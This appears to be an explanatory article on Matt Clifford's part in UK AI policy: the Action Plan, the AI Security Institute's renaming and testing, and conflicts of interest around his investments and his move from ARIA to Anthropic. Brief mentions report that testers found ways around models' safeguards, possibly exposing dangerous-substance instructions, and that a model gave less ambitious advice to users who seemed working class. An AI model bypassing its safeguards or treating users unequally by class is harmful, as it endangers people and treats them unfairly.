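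### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In 2024 the new Labour government asked Clifford to write a plan for how Britain could benefit from AI. The AI Opportunities Action Plan came out in January 2025 with 50 recommendations, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, appointed Clifford as his adviser on AI.

The plan recommended that the government expand the computing power it provides to researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. It also proposed "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections faster, and a National Data Library to make public datasets available to researchers and companies. Its most disputed proposal was to change copyright law so that developers could train models on published work more easily. Many musicians and authors opposed this change. For public services, the plan advised departments to find useful AI products, try them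 quickly on a small scale and then spread the ones that worked.

The plan focused on growth and gave safety a much smaller part. It recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding AISI, including its research on testing models, and help build a market for companies that check AI systems. It also called for more AI expertise among regulators, but praised Britain's light approach to regulation as an advantage worth preserving. In 2023 Clifford had called for global regulation of AI. That is compatible with the plan's position, since a country can want a treaty and still avoid acting alone.

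Delivery has been uneven. The government named a first growth zone at Culham in Oxfordshire and others in north-east England and Wales, but choosing a site is much quicker than building a data centre and connecting it to the grid. Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in July 2025, although an earlier government had ordered it. The computing target isn't due until 2030. The government has also published a roadmap for companies that check AI systems and set up an £11m fund for them, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In April 2026 ministers still described the work on regulators' expertise as a commitment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

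### Did growth push safety aside?

Critics object first to the AI Safety Institute's change of name. In February 2025, a month after the plan, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a January 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the change inexplicable and said it muddled two distinct ideas. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment of a former AI chief of GCHQ as interim director later that year seemed to confirm the focus on national security.

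The change narrowed the institute's work, and people concerned about bias lost much more than those worried about catastrophe. At Bletchley, the institute's researchers had shown a model giving less ambitious advice when given clues that the user was working class, and Clifford told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk. AISI still studies whether AI could evade human control, and it supports a fund of up to £27m for alignment research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

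The lack of a law is stronger evidence. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, the November 2026 committee report found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including that ministers cannot require access to a model, make developers report incidents or stop a release. A government that had made safety its priority could have closed at least some of these gaps.

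Supporters of the change reply that the government had neglected AI adoption. In February 2024, before Clifford wrote his plan, a House of Lords committee said that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should give more weight to opportunity, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The peers warned that Britain would otherwise fall behind and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. The 2026 committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38bn a year to British output. After leaving Downing Street, Clifford made a similar case to an audience in Bradford, saying that countries can either shape a general-purpose technology themselves or watch it "happen somewhere else", according to Highfield's *How Britain can harness the AI revolution*.

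They can also show that the government kept AISI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the institute had over a hundred technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and developing testing software that other countries' institutes now use. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became the next AI adviser after Clifford left Downing Street in 2025.

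The timing also counts against the idea that growth displaced safety. Sunak's government hosted safety summits but it too declined to legislate, so the lack of legislation predates the Action Plan. The emphasis abroad changed as well. Clifford had expected France to host another safety summit, but in February 2025 it held an "AI Action Summit" that focused much more on investment. Under both governments, Britain kept its safety experts but gave them no power over the companies.

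In 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before their launch. In the debate in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around their safeguards, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. In September, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Clifford joined Anthropic that month.

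Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). It dropped the request in October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 3 December the UK government told Parliament in a published answer that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

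Ministers were describing what AISI does when companies co-operate, while the committee was asking what happens when they don't, so the two positions don't contradict each other. Events in September showed that the committee's question matters in practice. The testing arrangement that Clifford helped to negotiate has lasted three years, longer than many voluntary promises, but a company or a foreign government can still interrupt it.

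A law would help, though perhaps less than its supporters hope. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain and require developers to report incidents there. It would have much less power over a model that its developer trained and used only in California, or one that anyone could already download from China. The committee accepts that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, and it wants a global convention on AI safety alongside domestic law. The government says it will legislate "wherever necessary" and has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

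## The dispute over Clifford's public and private roles

Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser on 13 January 2025, an unpaid post due to last a year. He reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford*, and brought together a team from Downing Street and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI* adds that he was to help carry out his own Action Plan, including by advising on policies to grow the British AI industry. He also owned shares in companies in that industry, directly and through EF.

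### His investments

DSIT published a register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, which includes his stake in EF and about 40 other direct shareholdings. Some of the companies had an obvious interest in AI policy, such as Helsing, which develops AI for armed forces, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power.

His terms required him to try to sell one holding, his shares in the AI company Faculty. He could sell them for no more than they were worth when he signed, so he couldn't profit from any rise in their value after his appointment. He had sold them all by 24 February.

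Clifford kept his other AI shares, but he could not make new investments in AI or computing companies, change the size of his holdings without written permission, or take part in any public procurement decision. He also had to stay out of EF's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left the post. During the same period, EF could not invest in AI companies that he had coached since his appointment.

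A freeze stops an adviser from trading on what he hears in government, but he still benefits if a policy raises the value of shares he can't sell. The terms also required Clifford to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. Taken literally, that would have kept him out of much of the job, since he advised on how to make AI companies grow. The rule could work only for narrower decisions, such as whether to give a contract to a company he part-owned.

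DSIT did not publish everything Clifford told it. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* revealed in January 2025 that he had been on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40m fund that invests in AI, while writing the Action Plan. He stepped down that month, after the newsletter began asking questions. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and advised no AI company.

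EF also held about 12% of Accurx for Clifford and a group of other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27m in four years by selling messaging and booking software to the NHS. The register showed Clifford's unpaid seat on Accurx's board, but not this stake. He said he had never worked on health policy related to Accurx's business, although his plan encouraged public services in general to adopt AI products faster.

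In March 2025 the newsletter obtained a fuller list through a freedom of information request. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reports that EF had stakes in 449 technology companies, at least eight of which were involved in the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that supported the proposed change to copyright law. EF's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board. Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?* reports that the film director and peer Beeban Kidron, who opposed the change, said of Clifford that anyone who listens only to those who stand to benefit from a policy will hear that it is a great idea. An unnamed industry source told Democracy for Sale that entrepreneurs should of course be involved, but that one man with so many AI investments should not have written the policy.

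None of this shows that Clifford concealed his interests from the government. DSIT said he had declared them all, and Democracy for Sale understood that he had told officials about the Hakluyt role and EF's investments. The department is understood to have withheld the list of EF's investments because it was commercially sensitive. ARIA (2025) listed the Hakluyt role in its own register on 15 January, although another public body left it out. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, blamed the omissions on a "failure of government".

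The department had also been slow to disclose Clifford's interests the year before. His formal appointment as lead reviewer for the Action Plan ended on 3 September 2024, but DSIT first published his interests on 10 October, in answer to an information request. The public therefore couldn't check them while he held the appointment. In its *Response* (2024), DSIT said it had no count of the conflicts it had identified, but had agreed "comprehensive and robust" measures to manage them. Earlier disclosure would have let people who disagreed with Clifford, on copyright for example, judge his advice for themselves.

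Clifford announced in June 2025 that he would leave at the end of July. He said an ill family member needed more of his time, and called the work a year-long "tour of duty", according to Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*. Downing Street confirmed that he was leaving for family reasons, and Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025) reported that he and Downing Street were still on good terms. There is no evidence that the dispute over his investments caused him to leave.

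### The move to Anthropic

In spring 2026 Clifford gave up his executive role at EF and became its non-executive chair for one day a week, according to de la Maza's *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role*. He was still chair of ARIA. The science minister later told MPs that officials had learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). They assessed the conflict of interest and in August agreed safeguards that would let him keep the ARIA post.

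Anthropic announced Clifford's appointment as managing director of international affairs on 2 September. He leads its work with governments outside North America, including the British government. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes the job as full-time. Clifford reports to Tino Cuéllar, who heads a policy and global affairs team of 70, according to The Stack. Clifford said he had joined because no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact. He argued that people everywhere want "real agency" over the technology and that Anthropic takes that seriously.

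Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it a "clear conflict of interest" for Clifford to remain chair of a body that spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too large for recusal to resolve.

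According to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026), Clifford announced on 7 September that he would leave ARIA so that his new job didn't become a "distraction" from its work. He did not say the original arrangement had been wrong. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Both may be true, since criticism from Parliament can make a post hard to keep even if nobody asks for a resignation.

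The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked Clifford to stay in the ARIA post until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement. He presumably left then, though by 1 November he was already using the past tense for the post on his website. The government doesn't appear to have announced a successor.

### How the safeguards were meant to work

Under the August arrangement, Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and would not use information from ARIA to its advantage. McDonald's department added further safeguards for the two months after the resignation:

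- Clifford had to withdraw from discussions and decisions about the wider AI sector, including on funding, if they might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
- He could not use what he learned at ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA was not to share sensitive information about the company or the AI sector inappropriately.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford could not see papers or join discussions about possible ones.
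- He could not use the post, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- If Anthropic took a public position that might conflict with his duties at ARIA, he had to raise it.

ARIA's chief executive had to brief the board on these rules, and ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it had applied them.

Anthropic already supplied ARIA under a commercial licence, as did other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in the commercial discussions and couldn't see them, because ARIA's executives handled them behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. McDonald's ban covered new partnerships and did not mention the existing licence.

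### Could recusal work for ARIA's chair?

The department, ARIA and Anthropic thought that recusal and separation were enough, and the way ARIA makes decisions supports their view. A chair who doesn't choose projects or suppliers has few chances to favour his employer. Anthropic pointed out that ARIA's executives decide on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Gur likewise told MPs in 2025 that programme directors choose the projects. Clifford had also told the department about the job before it became public, so officials had time to assess it. The Next Web criticised the arrangement but wrote that nobody had accused him of impropriety and that no evidence suggested any.

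There is also a practical case for tolerating some conflicts of interest. ARIA wants a chair who knows technology and investment, and people who know those fields well tend to have jobs or shares in them. If the government excluded everyone with an interest, it would have fewer candidates, and many of them would know less about AI.

But besides voting on projects, a chair oversees the chief executive, helps to set the agency's direction and hears about research before it is public. Clifford could recuse himself from a meeting about Anthropic, but he would still know what he had heard in another meeting about a promising British company. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling objected that Anthropic might want to buy such a company. He counted at least four startups that Anthropic had bought in 2026, including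 a biotech firm for a reported $400m. The safeguards prohibited Clifford from using such information for Anthropic, but it would be hard to tell whether it had influenced his advice.

The two sides disagree about how much of ARIA's work the conflict affected. If it covered only contracts with Anthropic, Clifford would seldom have had to leave board discussions. Onwurah argued that much of ARIA's research is about AI or uses it, so decisions that do not directly involve Anthropic could still affect the company. Suppose the board discussed a programme to make AI chips cheaper. Clifford could probably stay under the September rules, because every developer would gain and Anthropic's benefit would not be disproportionate. If the programme instead supported a British rival to Anthropic, he would probably have to leave. The rules left this judgement largely to Clifford himself, who would have to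 make it each time, often before it was clear who would benefit.

Stricter recusal would reduce this problem but leave ARIA with a part-time chair who is absent from discussions of one of its most important fields. That might be tolerable for two months, with a new chair on the way, but it is a poor arrangement for a whole term. Clifford completed his first full term in August, as officials were assessing the conflict, which gave the government an opportunity to replace him. McDonald wrote that he was confident in the safeguards for the "short transition period", but he did not answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict becomes too large for recusal.

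Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, had asked Reynolds to publish the department's assessments and advice as well as the safeguards. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked what criteria officials had used and how they had weighed the appearance of a conflict. McDonald's letter to Onwurah only partly met Byrne's request. He gave the date officials learned of the job, summarised the August safeguards and set out the September ones. He said officials had followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, but did not publish their assessment or advice. The government does not appear to have published them since, and it is unclear whether Reynolds replied to Byrne separately.

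The missing assessment matters because officials may have had a good answer to Onwurah's objection. They could have counted how many of ARIA's recent board decisions would have required Clifford to leave the meeting. The fewer there were, the stronger the department's case that he could still do the job. ARIA's fortnightly reports could provide similar evidence for the interim period.

### Inside knowledge and dependence on American firms

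Some critics objected to Clifford taking the Anthropic job even if he left ARIA. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that when someone leaves government and soon takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company, it can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Such knowledge could include which rules ministers were prepared to drop, or how far they would go to keep a company's investment. Clifford had also helped negotiate the 2023 testing agreement with Anthropic and other developers, and would now represent one of them.

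Darling was more worried about Britain's dependence on American technology. He argued that British AI companies would now compete for government contracts against a man whose contacts came partly from a job promoting those companies. He cited an investigation that found an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to American technology firms and venture capital groups. Kidron told the Guardian that rebuilding trust requires a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens. Clifford is one of several public figures to have made such a move. Sunak has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI.

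Inside knowledge loses value with time, and Clifford had left Downing Street 13 months before he joined Anthropic. Britain had also changed prime minister since he left. His contacts and his understanding of how ministers and officials make decisions will stay useful for longer, and companies hire heads of government relations partly for these. Britain might also benefit from having someone inside Anthropic who understands British concerns, and Clifford's stated reason for joining suggests that he hopes to be that person. But Anthropic pays him, so he will have to represent the company when its interests differ from Britain's.

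### The rules on leaving government

Britain's Business Appointment Rules restrict the jobs that former ministers and many former officials can take. Until the government abolished it, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) applied the rules to former ministers and the most senior officials. For example, ACOBA reviewed Sunak's 2025 move to Anthropic in its *Business appointment application* (2025). It found no sign that the job was a reward for his decisions in office and noted that the 14 months since he left had made his information less current, but it still imposed restrictions for two years from the day he left office.

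| | Sunak | Clifford |
|---|---|---|
| Last post in Downing Street | Prime minister | Unpaid adviser |
| Gap before joining Anthropic | 14 months | 13 months |
| Job at Anthropic | Part-time internal adviser | Full-time lead on governments outside North America |
| Lobbying the UK government | Banned for two years after leaving office | No ban in his published terms as adviser |
| Advising on UK government contracts | Banned for two years after leaving office | No ban in his published terms as adviser |
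| Confidential information | Must not use or disclose it | Bound by a confidentiality clause |

Clifford's published terms as adviser do not mention the Business Appointment Rules. The rules probably did not cover him, because he was not a minister or, as far as the terms show, a civil servant or political adviser on the government payroll. The terms did require him, when he left, to discuss with DSIT's top official whether any information he held should affect his investments. The ten-week limit on his work at EF would have ended in early October 2025. The terms did not prevent him from later joining an AI company or lobbying ministers for it.

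Stricter rules for Sunak make sense, because a former prime minister has had far more power and seen far more secrets than an unpaid adviser. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, is a closer comparison, because he too had been an adviser and was joining Anthropic to work on external affairs. ACOBA cleared him to take the job but told him not to approach ministers or officials about government policy on the company's behalf, reasoning that people could easily see it as lobbying if he made the first contact. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to Clifford, who had advised a prime minister on AI in particular and was taking a job that consists of dealing with governments.

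Darling wants a law that would impose a cooling-off period on anyone who moves from making policy to a company affected by it. Such a law could close the gap for unpaid advisers, though it might make some experts less willing to give their time to government. A one-year cooling-off period would have expired before Clifford joined Anthropic, while a two-year period would have lasted until the end of July 2027. Neither would have settled the argument over ARIA, because the period starts when someone leaves a public post, and Clifford had planned to stay.
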